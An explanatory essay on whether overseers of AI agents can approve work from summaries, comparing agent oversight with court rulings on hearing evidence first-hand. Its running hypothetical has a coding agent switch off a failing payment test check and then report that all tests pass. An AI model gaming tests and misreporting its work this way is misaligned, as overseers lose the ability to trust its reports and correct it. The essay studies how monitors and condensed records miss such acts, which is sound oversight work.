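# Must an AI overseer see the full trajectory it approves, or can it review a summary?

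## What an overseer of an AI agent can look at

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by taking actions as well as writing text. A person gives it an instruction, and a program called the agent harness passes the model's requests to tools such as a command line, a web browser or a file editor. The model receives each tool's result and produces its next action, repeating this until it stops. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from the AI developer Anthropic, uses "transcript" or "trajectory" for the complete record of one run, including its outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) adds that the record is ordered and that each step is a single call to the model or to a tool.

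The overseer is the person or model that approves, rejects or grades what an agent did or proposes to do. Overseers often work from a condensed record, meaning anything shorter that is used in place of the full trajectory. The danger is omission, where the condensed record leaves out a fact from the trajectory that matters to the verdict.

### One run of 400 steps

In an invented example, a developer at an online shop asks a coding agent to fix a failing payment test. The test sends the same card charge request twice and checks that the customer paid only once. It fails because the shop's code charges twice. The agent repeatedly opens files, tries a repair, and runs the test, but the test keeps failing. At step 212, it edits the test file so that the check no longer runs, and the test passes. The agent spends the remaining 188 steps tidying code and running the rest of the test suite, then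 tells the developer that all tests pass.

That sentence is accurate, and the shop still charges some customers twice.

### Why overseers do not simply read everything

Some runs are longer than four hundred steps. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) describe a run in which an agent had to produce a machine-learning research paper. The main agent made 554 tool calls and launched 79 sub-agents, to which it delegated parts of the work. Together they generated almost 13 million tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one), 89% of them inside the sub-agents. The harness also compacted the main agent's context eight times, replacing earlier material with a shorter version to free up space, so the agent was working partly from a condensed record of its run. Pilditch and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, call the difficulty of reviewing such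 runs a "human attention bottleneck", because reviewers need scarce expertise and have to connect events that lie far apart, and their hours cannot grow as fast as the volume of transcripts.

Ordinary runs also take a long time to read. Pisupati and colleagues cite an estimate that a person needs about two hours to annotate one trajectory on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs that would each take an experienced engineer about one hour. Reading the agent's work carefully can therefore take longer than doing the job by hand, which removes much of the reason for having an agent. Their own annotators only judged errors that an AI had already flagged, but still spent about 20 minutes on each customer-service trajectory and 30 on each data-science one.

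Many deployed agents run for so few steps that a person can read them all. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. The dispute over condensed records concerns long runs, which developers are now building agents to handle.

### Before the action or after the run

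An overseer can approve an action before the agent takes it, or judge the work after the run. For approval, the harness pauses, shows the overseer the proposed step, and waits for permission. After the run, the overseer accepts, rejects or scores the completed work.

Approving an action before it happens can prevent harm, which a later review can at best undo. But the approver can't see what the agent will do next. A developer who saw the edit at step 212 would see an agent switching off a check, which programmers do for legitimate reasons while debugging, and could not know whether the agent would restore it. A reader of the finished run knows that it never did. Pisupati and colleagues built this asymmetry into their data. The AI judging each step received only what the agent had at that point, while the human annotators could look at the whole trajectory.

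Step-by-step approval also works poorly on long runs. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) points out that a long unattended run leaves no one to review every action before it executes. People who do attempt such review stop paying attention. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions and, partway through each one, replaced a single prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, and its block rate did not fall as sessions grew longer.

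Anthropic was arguing for its own product, and the testers were not guarding their own code, so 13.6% may understate the rate for a developer with a live database at stake. The decline over a session is harder to attribute to the set-up. The same article reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, against 3% of requests to take a single action. People reject plans over taste as well as safety, so the comparison is loose. Still, a plan is one short document covering many actions, and users seem to give it more thought than they give the hundredth permission prompt.

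The automated check in that experiment is an AI judge, a model that oversees by reading a record and returning a verdict or score. AI judges can work at either moment, and they too can read more or less of the trajectory. They may not check every step. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a design in which edits to files inside the project go through without a call to the judge, because a person can review them afterwards through version control, the system that stores every earlier version of a file. Step 212 is such an edit, so under this design it would be assessed only in the review after the run.

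### The kinds of condensed record

The condensed record that takes the least effort to produce is the self-report, which the agent being judged writes about its own work, usually as a closing message. An independent summary is written by someone else, usually another model. Transect, software presented by Pilditch and colleagues, produces an elaborate independent summary in the form of a timeline of the run. AI judges label each phase of activity on the timeline, and each label links to the steps behind it. The developers stress that the labels can be wrong, but a reader who doubts a label can check it against those steps.

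Extracts are passages copied unaltered from the trajectory, and their usefulness depends on how they are selected. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) proposes grouping them around the decisions that a user ought to verify, with links to their sources. The judge in Claude Code uses a much cruder rule and receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent cannot persuade the judge to approve, and removes the tool outputs because an attacker might have planted instructions in them.

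A program can also shorten the log mechanically, with no model composing a summary. Phan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents*, describe a system that squeezes each trajectory into 50,000 characters before an AI judge reads it. In one of their data sets the average trace ran to about 83,000 characters and the longest to about 361,000. The program first assigns each step a status, "ok", "warning" or "error", by matching the output against a list of patterns, with "ok" as the default. It then rewrites bulky tool outputs in compact formats and replaces repeated text with a short marker. If step *i* has an output of length ℓᵢ, the program grants it a budget cᵢ such that

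min(ℓᵢ, M) ≤ cᵢ ≤ ℓᵢ,

where the guaranteed minimum M is smallest for "ok" steps and largest for errors, and where all the budgets together must fit the space available. It trims the longest "ok" outputs first and turns to warnings and errors only if it has to.

The final state is the state of the world after the run, including files, databases and bookings. Unlike the other condensed records, it can contradict the trajectory. In Anthropic's example, an agent ends by announcing that it has booked a flight, but what counts is whether the airline's database holds a reservation. τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, grades mainly by comparing the final database with the one a correct run would have produced. Anthropic often prefers this approach to prescribing a sequence of steps, because agents find valid routes that test designers did not foresee. In the same guide, it still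 advises developers to read transcripts regularly, though it concedes that manual reading is slow and does not scale. Phan and colleagues argue for checking the path as well, because a correct answer can hide unsafe tool use or a policy breach along the way.

Applied to the payment test, the records compare as follows.

| Record | What the overseer learns about step 212 |
|---|---|
| Complete trajectory | The edit, the failed repairs before it and any reasoning beside it, provided the overseer notices one step among 400 |
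| Self-report | Nothing; "all tests pass" is accurate |
| Independent summary | The edit, if the summariser thought it worth a line; "updated the payment test" would be true and useless |
| Extracts | The edit, if the rule takes in every tool call; nothing, if it takes in only error messages or the last few steps |
| Mechanically shortened log | Perhaps the edit, but with no warning attached, since the edit succeeded and produced no error |
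| Final state | A passing test; or the missing check, if the overseer compares the test file with its earlier version |

Whether the shortened log would show the edit at step 212 is less certain than it looks. The system that Phan and colleagues built trims what tools return and, where possible, keeps what the agent sent to them, which includes the edit. But 50,000 characters over 400 steps is an average of 125 characters a step, and if the text is still too long after trimming, the program cuts it off.

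The last row of the table shows why records shouldn't be ranked by length. A developer who kept a copy of the original test and ran it again would catch the agent without reading any of its steps, while one who reran the test suite would see it pass and be reassured. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a study in which 36 people supervising a coding agent felt confident while missing silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would distinguish a good repair from a bad one. A condensed record is enough for the overseer if it contains the decisive fact, but how often summaries of real runs contain it has to be measured.

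### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act comes closest of any law to specifying how much an overseer has to read, but the two relevant articles apply only to systems it classes as high-risk.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout its lifetime, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The log must capture events relevant to spotting risks, to monitoring the product once it is on the market, and to monitoring by the deployer, the organisation that uses it. This is less than a full trajectory, and a log of tool calls without any of the agent's reasoning could plausibly satisfy the requirement. Deployers must generally keep the logs for at least six months under Article 26, as the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) notes.

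Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what those overseers must be able to do: understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. These requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate".

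Neither article specifies how much an overseer must read. A company could argue that a page of summaries lets its staff "duly monitor" an agent, and a critic could answer that nobody has monitored a run if nobody opened its record. The wording gives some support to both. Article 14 sets a number only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera to a database. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The rule doesn't specify what they must review.

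The duties do not bind anyone yet. The European Union postponed them in July 2026 through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products under Annex I. Guidance may eventually clarify what an overseer must read. The Commission's May 2026 draft covered only which systems count as high-risk and left the duties for later (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*). The shop's coding agent would probably not be covered anyway, because under the draft's approach, which the law firm Arthur Cox summarises, a system falls under Annex III only if its intended purpose matches a listed use.

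### Watching live, reading the record, reading less than the record

An overseer can watch events live, with the power to interrupt and ask questions. Alternatively, it can read the complete record afterwards, or a condensed one. Older institutions have argued about a similar choice for much longer.

Courts have mostly compared watching a witness live, as a trial judge does, with reading the complete record, as an appeal judge does. Lawyers who favour the trial judge argue that first-hand observation matters, especially of the witness's demeanour (face, voice, posture and hesitations). Many legal systems express this preference as a principle of immediacy, which requires whoever decides the facts to take in the evidence directly. Others express it through the standard of review, the rule on how far a higher body may depart from the findings of the body that heard the evidence. At one extreme,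 the higher body decides de novo, meaning afresh and without deference. Psychologists have tested much the same comparison by showing people liars on video or in transcript.

An overseer of an AI agent usually chooses between the complete record and a condensed one. An agent has no facial expressions to observe, and most of what it does is already text, so someone who reads the full trajectory the next day has nearly everything a live observer had except the chance to step in. The reader can still question the agent, but its answer is another self-report. A transcript of a witness's testimony omits the witness's manner but keeps the words, whereas a summary of a trajectory omits some of the words and may leave out a step that matters to the overseer's decision.

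The legal and psychological findings therefore transfer only in part. If judges could assess witnesses as well from a transcript as in the courtroom, that would be a good reason to trust an overseer who reads the full trajectory, but not one who reads only a summary. Rules on officials who decide from staff summaries are much closer to the AI case.

There are three main views on what the overseer needs to see. The first is that the overseer must see the full trajectory, because whoever shortens it has already decided which facts count. The second is that a good summary is enough, because attention is scarce and an overseer can decide as well from the decisive facts as from all of them. The third is that the work should be split between one party who reads the full trajectory and reaches a finding, and another who checks that finding without reading it all.

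## The case for seeing the original evidence

Criminal procedure contains the most developed defence of immediacy, the principle that judges should hear evidence first-hand. Lawyers in continental Europe adopted it largely in reaction to courts that decided from summaries. Transparency International Ukraine traces that history in its region. Under the seventeenth-century code of the Tsardom of Muscovy, investigators recorded and summarised what the parties told them, and judges often ruled without seeing anyone involved. After a judicial reform in 1864, judges again heard witnesses in person. In the Ukrainian lands under Austrian rule, a code of 1873 required judges to hear defendants, witnesses and experts in person. The court could read out a record of earlier questioning only if the witness had died, disappeared or fallen seriously ill, or if both sides agreed.

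Defenders of immediacy distrust the written record because someone wrote it for a purpose. The investigator picks the questions, decides which answers to record, and rewrites halting speech as fluent prose. A judge who receives only the finished document can check whether it is consistent but cannot know what the investigator left out. Even an honest investigator who already suspects the accused will tend to record what fits that suspicion.

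### What immediacy requires

German lawyers divide the principle of immediacy into a formal and a material part. Formal immediacy means that the judges who decide must take in the evidence themselves. Under section 261 of the German Code of Criminal Procedure, the court reaches its own free conviction from the whole hearing, so it can't rely on a document in the file that nobody raised in the courtroom. Section 226 requires the judges to be present throughout. Material immediacy means that the court must go to the source closest to the fact. If proof depends on what a person perceived, section 250 requires the court to examine that person at the hearing and forbids substituting a written statement or the record of an earlier interview. The code allows some exceptions, for example when a witness has died.

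A court can satisfy formal immediacy without material immediacy, or the reverse. For example, judges can attend every day of a trial but hear no witnesses because a clerk reads out police statements instead. For the overseer of an AI agent, material immediacy would mean examining the trajectory instead of the agent's self-report, and formal immediacy would mean that the person who approves the run is the one who examines the evidence.

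In *Overturning an acquittal without hearing the decisive witness*, a press release from 2026, the European Court of Human Rights describes immediacy as a requirement that courts use original, primary evidence. The Court, which hears complaints against the states that signed the European Convention on Human Rights, derived this principle from the right to a "fair hearing" in Article 6, which doesn't mention immediacy. It judges whether the proceedings as a whole were fair, and does not retry cases or decide which evidence national courts may admit. It treats the chance to confront a witness in front of the judge who will decide the case as an important part of fairness.

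### Brunell and McArdle v. the Netherlands

That press release announced the judgment of the European Court of Human Rights in *Brunell and McArdle v. the Netherlands* (2026), delivered on 1 September. The case began in February 2009, when a man's dismembered body was found beside a dyke in Amsterdam. Phone data showed that a man identified only as X had been staying in the Rotterdam flat where the victim died. X at first refused to speak. After reading the case file, he told investigators that two Irishmen staying with him, Kenneth Brunell and Barry McArdle, had stabbed the victim while he was out buying drinks for about 20 minutes, and had later cut up the body with a chainsaw. In December 2015 X was questioned by an investigating judge, who in the Dutch system gathers evidence before trial, and by the defence lawyers.

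The Amsterdam Regional Court heard both defendants in April 2017 but had X's evidence only in writing. It convicted the two men of disposing of the body, sentenced each to two years, and acquitted them of the killing because it did not trust X's account. The phone data suggested that if anyone had left the flat that evening, it was Brunell and not X. The victim had a large wound on his chin, which X had not mentioned. The judges also saw a real possibility that X had taken part in the killing and was blaming the others to clear himself.

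The prosecutor appealed. McArdle's lawyer asked the Amsterdam Court of Appeal to hear X if it was inclined to see the evidence differently, and pointed out that X, whose acquittal of the killing was by then final, could no longer refuse to answer. The court declined because the investigating judge had already questioned him. In May 2018 it convicted both men of manslaughter and sentenced each to 13 years. It accepted that X's statements called for caution, but found that the phone data and the DNA of McArdle and the victim on the chainsaw supported them. The Dutch Supreme Court upheld the convictions.

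The Dutch government had a good argument in Strasbourg. In earlier cases, such as *Júlíus Þór Sigurþórsson v. Iceland* (2019), the first court had heard the testimony in person and the appeal court had not. In this case, neither court had heard it in person. Both read the same record of the same interview and disagreed about its worth, and the second explained its view in detail. The government could fairly ask why a written record that was good enough for an acquittal wasn't good enough for a conviction.

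The seven judges rejected this unanimously. Their reasoning, in paragraphs 65 to 72, rests on an earlier finding that the phone and DNA evidence could place the defendants in the flat but couldn't show what had happened there. Only X's account did that, so it was decisive. When the decisive witness was absent from the trial, the European Court applies its "most searching scrutiny" and looks for safeguards that make up for the absence. It had accepted transcripts before, but only where nobody contested the witness's credibility. Brunell and McArdle had contested X's credibility throughout, and the Regional Court had found him unreliable. In principle, an appeal court with full power over the facts may not use such a statement against the accused for the first time without hearing the person who made it. Whether a witness seems trustworthy depends partly on demeanour and manner of speaking,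 which recorded words cannot fully capture. Nothing had prevented the Court of Appeal from calling X, and the Supreme Court could not correct the failure to do so because it reviewed only points of law.

None of this quite explains why it made no difference that the Regional Court had not heard X either. The best explanation is that the European Court was examining the conviction rather than comparing the two courts, since it stressed that none of the judges who *convicted* the men had heard X. A court that believes a witness on paper can send the accused to prison for 13 years, whereas one that doubts him leaves them presumed innocent, as they already were. This reading makes the judgment coherent, but less concerned with accuracy than the passage on demeanour suggests. If a transcript is an inadequate basis for believing X, it is also inadequate for disbelieving him, yet the European Court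 did not object to the acquittal.

The Dutch Regional Court heard Brunell and McArdle in person. The Dutch Court of Appeal did not, because they sent their lawyers instead, yet it said the case depended on their credibility as well as X's. The European Court mentioned this difference but gave it little weight.

The judgment is probably final. Either side had three months to ask for a rehearing by the seventeen-judge Grand Chamber. A judgment becomes final if that period expires without a request, according to *Grand Chamber Panel's decisions* (2026), another European Court press release. The period expired on 1 December 2026, and no request was publicly known by 5 December. A request made shortly before the deadline could still be pending, since the panel that screens requests took until 21 September to deal with judgments delivered on 19 May.

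Even a final judgment doesn't clear the two men. The European Court said the best remedy would be to reopen the Dutch proceedings, and a Dutch court that heard X could convict them again.

### The cases behind the judgment

The European Court had been developing this rule for more than a decade. In *Cutean v. Romania* (2014), it held that the judges who decide a criminal case should have been present throughout the proceedings and the gathering of evidence. In two cases against Moldova, *Lazu* (2016) and *Dan (no. 2)* (2020), it applied the principle to appeal courts that overturn acquittals. An appeal court may still disagree with the lower court about what the law means, or how it applies to settled facts, without recalling witnesses.

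In *Svanidze v. Georgia* (2019), the problem was a change of judge. A patient had died of internal bleeding at a hospital where Tina Svanidze ran the gynaecology department, and prosecutors accused her and two colleagues of failing to treat the patient in time. The first judge heard seventeen witnesses, then separated Svanidze's case because she was too ill to attend and asked for another judge to finish it. The new judge refused to rehear any of the witnesses and convicted her from the transcripts.

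Those transcripts were complete, and the European Court still found the trial unfair. Svanidze disputed specific facts, such as when an ultrasound took place and whether an anaesthetist was available, and the judge settled them by reading testimony the witnesses had given to someone else. The European Court held that, without seeing the witnesses, he could not form his own view of their credibility and was less able to understand the evidence. It contrasted his position as a judge sitting alone with *Graviano v. Italy* (2005), where only one of eight judges had changed and the other seven had heard all the evidence.

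*Orhan Şahin v. Türkiye* (2024) comes closest to an experiment. A young man, A.Y., lit a home-made bomb at a demonstration and it exploded in his hand. He told police that Orhan Şahin had been present when others gave him the bomb and had urged him on. In court he took this back, saying first that Şahin was not there and later that Şahin was there but kept silent. Two of the three judges at the first trial convicted Şahin of belonging to a terrorist organisation, but the court acquitted him of the bombing. The third judge, the only one who had watched A.Y. give that evidence in court, would have acquitted him of everything. A higher court, which heard no witnesses, decided that Şahin was guilty of the bombing too and sent the case back. Three new judges refused to hear A.Y. and sentenced Şahin to life imprisonment.

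The European Court observed that judges who had seen A.Y. were more lenient than judges who had not, and took this as a sign of why immediacy matters. This is weak evidence, because nobody knows which judges were right, and the last three were hardly independent, since they adopted the higher court's wording. More tellingly, those three copied the first court's assessment of A.Y.'s character and sincerity almost word for word, but cut the phrase explaining that the first court's judges had learned this through immediacy. Readers of the second judgment would find a confident assessment of a witness and no sign that the judges who wrote it had never met him.

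A summary of an agent's run can mislead an overseer. If a summariser writes that the agent "temporarily adjusted the payment test while debugging", and the overseer copies the phrase into an approval note, the note records the change as temporary even though nobody checked that it was.

### When a transcript is enough

The European Court of Human Rights has never required judges to hear every witness themselves. When a judge falls ill, retires or moves to another court, the European Court allows the replacement to work from transcripts if the witness's credibility is not in issue. It accepted this in *P.K. v. Finland* (2002), where the presiding judge changed during the trial but three lay judges stayed throughout and nobody had challenged the witness. It reached a similar result in *Mellors v. the United Kingdom* (2003), again because the witness's credibility was undisputed.

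*Famulyak v. Ukraine* (2019) shows how much other support a transcript may need. An appeal court had overturned a robbery conviction for largely technical reasons and ordered a retrial before a new judge. She questioned the victim, but he did not return for the defence's cross-examination, and three police officers never appeared at the retrial. The European Court found no unfairness, because the defence had cross-examined all four witnesses at the first trial and the new judge had the transcript. The officers' evidence also wasn't decisive, and the appeal court had never doubted that the attack took place.

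The rule therefore depends on what is in dispute. A judge can read a witness's evidence if it is minor or everybody believes it, but must hear the witness, unless that is impossible, if the evidence is contested and decides the case. Applied to an agent's run, this rule would let an overseer rely on a summary for the 188 steps of tidying and testing, but require them to read the original record of step 212. This division of effort is sensible, provided somebody has noticed that step 212 needs checking.

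### Which reasons apply to an AI agent

Courts tend to conflate four reasons for immediacy: accuracy, the chance to ask questions, fairness to the accused, and the judge's personal responsibility. Each applies differently to an agent whose conduct already consists of text.

Much of the argument from accuracy concerns demeanour, which an agent doesn't have, and psychologists dispute whether demeanour helps people spot lies. The rest of the argument is stronger for agents than for courts. No court in the Dutch case could look at the killing, and even a live hearing would have produced only X's account of it. In a trajectory, the tool calls are the agent's acts, which the harness logged as they happened. Someone who opens step 212 sees the edit to the test file, much as a judge with camera footage from inside the flat would have seen who held the knife. The agent's closing message, by contrast,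 is a participant's account of its own conduct, as X's statement was.

The reasoning text in a trajectory is less reliable than the tool calls. A model's written explanation of an action may not match what caused it, so an overseer should treat the explanation as the model's claim, even though it is part of the original record. The explanation might help show why the agent switched off the check, but the edit itself proves that it did.

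Being able to question a witness matters because whoever wrote the record could not foresee what a later reader would want to know. The Court of Appeal could have asked X about the phone data and the wound on the victim's chin. Brunell and McArdle complained that it had instead supplied explanations for him. Questioning an agent yields only another self-report, but an overseer can do things with the record that a judge cannot do with a witness. The developer at the online shop can search all 400 steps for edits to test files, or restart the agent from step 211 in a copy of the project to see what it does. Both require someone to keep the full trajectory and give the overseer access to it, but nobody has to read all of it.

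Fairness to the accused carries over least to AI oversight. It explains why the European Court objected to the conviction and not to the acquittal, but rejecting an agent's work does not send anyone to prison. The more harmful mistake in oversight is usually a wrongful approval, so a similar rule for agents would have to be reversed. An overseer could reject a run based on an alarming summary, which would mean repeating some work, but would need to consult the trajectory before approving. That would take a lot of reviewing, because overseers approve most of what they see. The original concern for fairness does apply when an agent's work decides something about a person, for example by screening out a job applicant. The applicant has much the same interest as Brunell and McArdle had in a decision-maker who looks at the evidence.

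Personal responsibility is the strongest reason for seeing the original evidence. In *Brunell and McArdle* the European Court held that those responsible for deciding guilt should, in principle, be able to hear the witnesses. The US Supreme Court similarly wrote of officials in *Morgan v. United States* (1936) that "the one who decides must hear". A signature is supposed to add a second judgment to the first. The judges who sentenced Şahin to life imprisonment added no judgment on A.Y.'s credibility, because they had nothing of their own to base one on. Likewise, a developer who approves a run after reading only "all tests pass" just adds a name to the agent's opinion of its own work. This argument would hold even if self-reports were nearly always accurate, because the approval would still add no information to what the agent had already reported.

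### The cost of hearing everyone again

Immediacy, the requirement that judges hear the evidence themselves, places a heavy burden on courts, and Ukraine is debating that burden unusually openly. The country's High Anti-Corruption Court tries large cases that last for years, usually before a panel of judges. If one of them leaves, article 319 of the criminal procedure code requires the trial to start again. The trial can continue only if the parties don't insist on a restart and the new judge, after studying the file, sees no need for one. Defendants in corruption cases rarely agree to continue. The code also allows a substitute judge to sit through a long trial, but a court already short of judges can seldom spare one.

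Transparency International Ukraine describes the trial of Olena Polishchuk, a former agriculture ministry official accused of bribery. A judge left the trial in June 2023, and to save time the panel carried on with a replacement. It sentenced Polishchuk to eight years in February 2024. On appeal, the defence lawyers had asked for an acquittal and not for a new trial. The appeal judges ordered a new trial anyway, by two votes to one, because the panel had continued against the defence's wishes. The dissenting judge argued that immediacy is not absolute and that Ukrainian law already allows many exceptions to it.

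The question has since reached the country's Supreme Court. The legal newspaper Закон і Бізнес reported on 9 November that a panel there wants to depart from three of the court's earlier rulings (*Чи завжди заміна судді в колегії тягне новий початок судового розгляду*, 2026; the title asks whether replacing a judge always means starting again). The appellant is a judge who was sentenced to seven years for taking a $2,000 bribe, and whose trial continued after one member of the bench changed. The panel thinks an objection from one side should force a restart only if it shows a real threat to immediacy, and has referred the case to the court's joint criminal chamber.

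Other countries have different rules for replacing a judge mid-trial. In Germany and Lithuania the trial starts again unless a substitute judge has been sitting in. Poland allows the new judge to study the file and say whether any evidence needs repeating. In Italy, since the 2019 *Bajrami* ruling, a party can insist on questioning a witness again only if the court failed to record the earlier testimony on audio or video, or if the judge sees a need. Transparency International Ukraine wants Ukraine's parliament to adopt a similar rule. A defendant could no longer force a restart where full recordings exist, but could still ask the court, with reasons, to recall a key witness. The organisation campaigns against corruption, so it has an interest in seeing these trials finish. It also believes the Strasbourg cases are moving towards accepting recordings as a substitute for presence. *Brunell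 and McArdle* gives that view little support, although the record in that case was written and the European Court did not have to decide whether video would have been enough.

These reforms save time for witnesses and courtrooms, but they spare the new judge hardly any reading. A replacement in Warsaw or Rome still has to go through the complete file or recording. The reforms relax the requirement of live presence, which an overseer of agents has little need of, and they don't permit anyone to decide from a summary. Reviewing agents also avoids the problem that makes rehearing so unattractive in court. By the time of the Dutch appeal, X would have been describing an evening nine years in the past, whereas a stored trajectory is as complete years later as on the day of the run, and reviewing it takes only the reader's time.

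One of the exceptions cited by the dissenting judge in Polishchuk's case does reduce the reading. In a 2021 ruling, Ukraine's Supreme Court allowed a trial court to examine only the parts of documents to which the parties draw its attention. Deciding from extracts can work there because each side has searched the file for whatever hurts the other. The developer at the online shop has no opposing side to do this. The agent that edited the test also wrote the closing message, and no one will draw attention to step 212 unless somebody assigns another person or model to search the trajectory for what that message left out.

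## The case for deciding on a summary

Government ministers sign more decisions than they could research themselves, and courts have long allowed them to rely on staff summaries, subject to conditions. These rulings are the strongest argument that an overseer can decide responsibly without reading the whole record.

### The Secretary and the stockyards

The American cases began with a dispute over fees at the Kansas City stockyards. A 1921 federal law let the Secretary of Agriculture cap the fees that market agencies charged for buying and selling livestock, but only after a "full hearing". An examiner took the testimony, an Assistant Secretary heard the lawyers' arguments, and in June 1933 the Secretary signed an order setting the rates. The agencies brought fifty lawsuits, alleging that he had not heard or read any of the evidence, had not read their briefs, and knew about the case only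 from talking to his staff.

The rule that "the one who decides must hear" comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Morgan v. United States* (1936). Courts treated the Secretary of Agriculture's findings of fact as conclusive, and Chief Justice Hughes reasoned that they deserved this weight only if the officer who made them had considered the evidence. The Assistant Secretary heard the arguments but took no responsibility for the order, which the Secretary made, allegedly without hearing them himself. If the Assistant Secretary had also made the order, the only question would have been whether the Secretary could delegate the job to him.

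The next paragraph of the opinion makes the rule much less strict. An examiner may take the evidence, "competent subordinates" may sift and analyse it, and the parties may argue in writing. So the Secretary can "hear" a case without reading everything, but must still "consider and appraise" the evidence that justifies the findings.

The order stated that the Secretary had carefully considered the entire record. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to treat that statement as conclusive, because that would let officials satisfy the law "by mere assertion". It sent the case back for a lower court to find out what the Secretary had done.

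The transcript ran to about 10,000 pages, plus more than 1,000 pages of statistics. The Secretary testified that he had dipped into it "to get its drift", decided that the agencies' briefs probably contained the essence of the evidence, and read those at home with a transcript of the oral argument. The department's Bureau of Animal Industry gave him 180 proposed findings, which he discussed with its officials and signed after changing a few rates. He said the order represented "my own independent reactions" to the Bureau's findings.

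A court that wanted officials to read the record could have struck the order down on that testimony alone. In *Morgan v. United States* (1938), the U.S. Supreme Court assumed that the Secretary understood the evidence well enough. It struck the order down mainly because the Bureau, after prosecuting the case against the agencies, had written the findings and discussed them privately with the Secretary without ever showing them to the agencies. Hughes compared this to a judge who lets one side's lawyer draft the findings in private and then adopts them.

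Five weeks later, when the U.S. Supreme Court refused to rehear the case, it described the fault more strictly, saying that the Secretary had not based the findings on his own consideration of the evidence. This is hard to reconcile with its earlier assumption that he understood the evidence. But the Court never suggested he should have read 10,000 pages, and even the agencies' lawyers conceded that he didn't have to. They argued that if the evidence on a disputed fact conflicted, the staff's analysis had to present both sides and let him decide.

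The Secretary reopened the matter and in 1939 fixed rates for the years in dispute. The agencies' lawyers again questioned him in court about how he had studied the record and consulted his staff. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), Justice Frankfurter wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that the Secretary should never have had to answer. He reasoned that questioning a judge this way would destroy judicial responsibility, and that officials deserve the same respect.

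The 1941 decision kept the duty to consider the evidence but made it much harder to enforce. Courts could no longer routinely ask how much the Secretary had read, though they could still ask who had prepared the findings, whether the other side had seen them and whether the evidence supported them. Overseers of AI agents have no comparable claim to privacy, and review software could log which steps they opened.

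### When an omission spoils the decision

When a board sends a committee to hear evidence, whether it may delegate the hearing is a separate question from whether its members have considered the evidence themselves. Both questions arose in a dispute over zoning in New Zealand's dairy industry. The Court of Appeal's *Jeffs and Others v New Zealand Dairy Production and Marketing Board* (1965) dealt with whether every member had to hear all the evidence. On further appeal, the Privy Council's *Jeffs and Others v New Zealand Dairy Production Marketing Board and Others* (1966) again separated the power to delegate from the duty to consider all the evidence.

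Australian judges have since worked out in more detail what a summary must contain. The leading case is the High Court's *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs and another v Peko-Wallsend Limited and others* (1986), which concerned a law under which a minister decided whether to accept a commissioner's recommendations to grant land to Aboriginal people. Chief Justice Gibbs wrote that a minister "cannot be expected to read for himself all the relevant papers" and may reasonably rely on a summary by departmental staff. The staff may leave out insignificant facts, but if they leave out a material fact that the minister is bound to consider, the minister has failed to consider it and the decision is unlawful.

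Justice Brennan said a decision-maker has to bring to mind "the salient facts which give shape and substance to the matter". That is a useful test of whether an omission matters, since it separates facts that could change the verdict from the many that couldn't.

The rule is also strict. The law treats what the department knows as what the minister knows, so a minister can't plead ignorance of a fact missing from the summary. Ministers may save time by relying on a summary, but the decision is invalid if the summary was bad. This gives departments a strong reason to write good summaries, and it partly answers the worry that a summary lets the person who signs escape responsibility.

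Later Australian judges refined the rules on when a summary is enough. In *Tickner v Chapman* (1995), about a minister's power to protect Aboriginal heritage sites, Chief Justice Black of the Federal Court accepted that staff could summarise technical material and perhaps some of the public's submissions. He thought the minister had to read other submissions in the original, such as one containing photographs. In *Carrascalao* (2017), the same court warned that a summary may be unsuitable if it weakens a substantive argument. It added that a minister whose summary refers to particular documents must at least consider whether to read them.

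### McQueen's 213 pages

The fullest defence of summaries is the High Court of Australia's judgment in *Minister for Immigration, Citizenship and Multicultural Affairs v McQueen* (2024). Joseph McQueen is an American citizen with an Australian partner and children in his care. Australian law requires the immigration minister to cancel the visa of anyone serving a full-time prison sentence for certain offences, and McQueen lost his in 2019. He could then argue that there was "another reason" to restore it. If he failed, he would stay in detention until Australia removed him.

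McQueen and his supporters sent in letters from his partner, his children and others, certificates from courses he had completed, medical information and a handwritten request. The file also contained a decision of the Western Australian parole board, which had released him after finding that he would not present an unacceptable risk to the community. With other relevant papers, the material came to 213 pages.

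Officials condensed it into a 13-page submission and drafted 15 pages of reasons for refusing. The minister chose to decide the case personally instead of leaving it to a delegate, so McQueen could not ask a tribunal to reconsider the merits. On 14 April 2021 the minister refused and adopted the draft reasons as his own. The evidence of his decision was a photograph of a ring binder open on someone's lap in a car.

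He signed draft reasons stating that he had considered McQueen's representations and documents. The courts found that he had read only the submission and the draft reasons. The record of the decision therefore misstated how he had made it, and the error came from text his staff had written in advance.

McQueen won twice in the Federal Court. The judge who first heard the case held that a minister who takes a decision personally must read the representations personally, because no one could grasp their "full sense and content" from the submission. *Respondent's Submissions* (McQueen, 2023) quotes the judge's explanation that summaries of such material tend to lose its detail and nuance. The judge also pointed out that the minister had not tried to show that the submission was complete and accurate.

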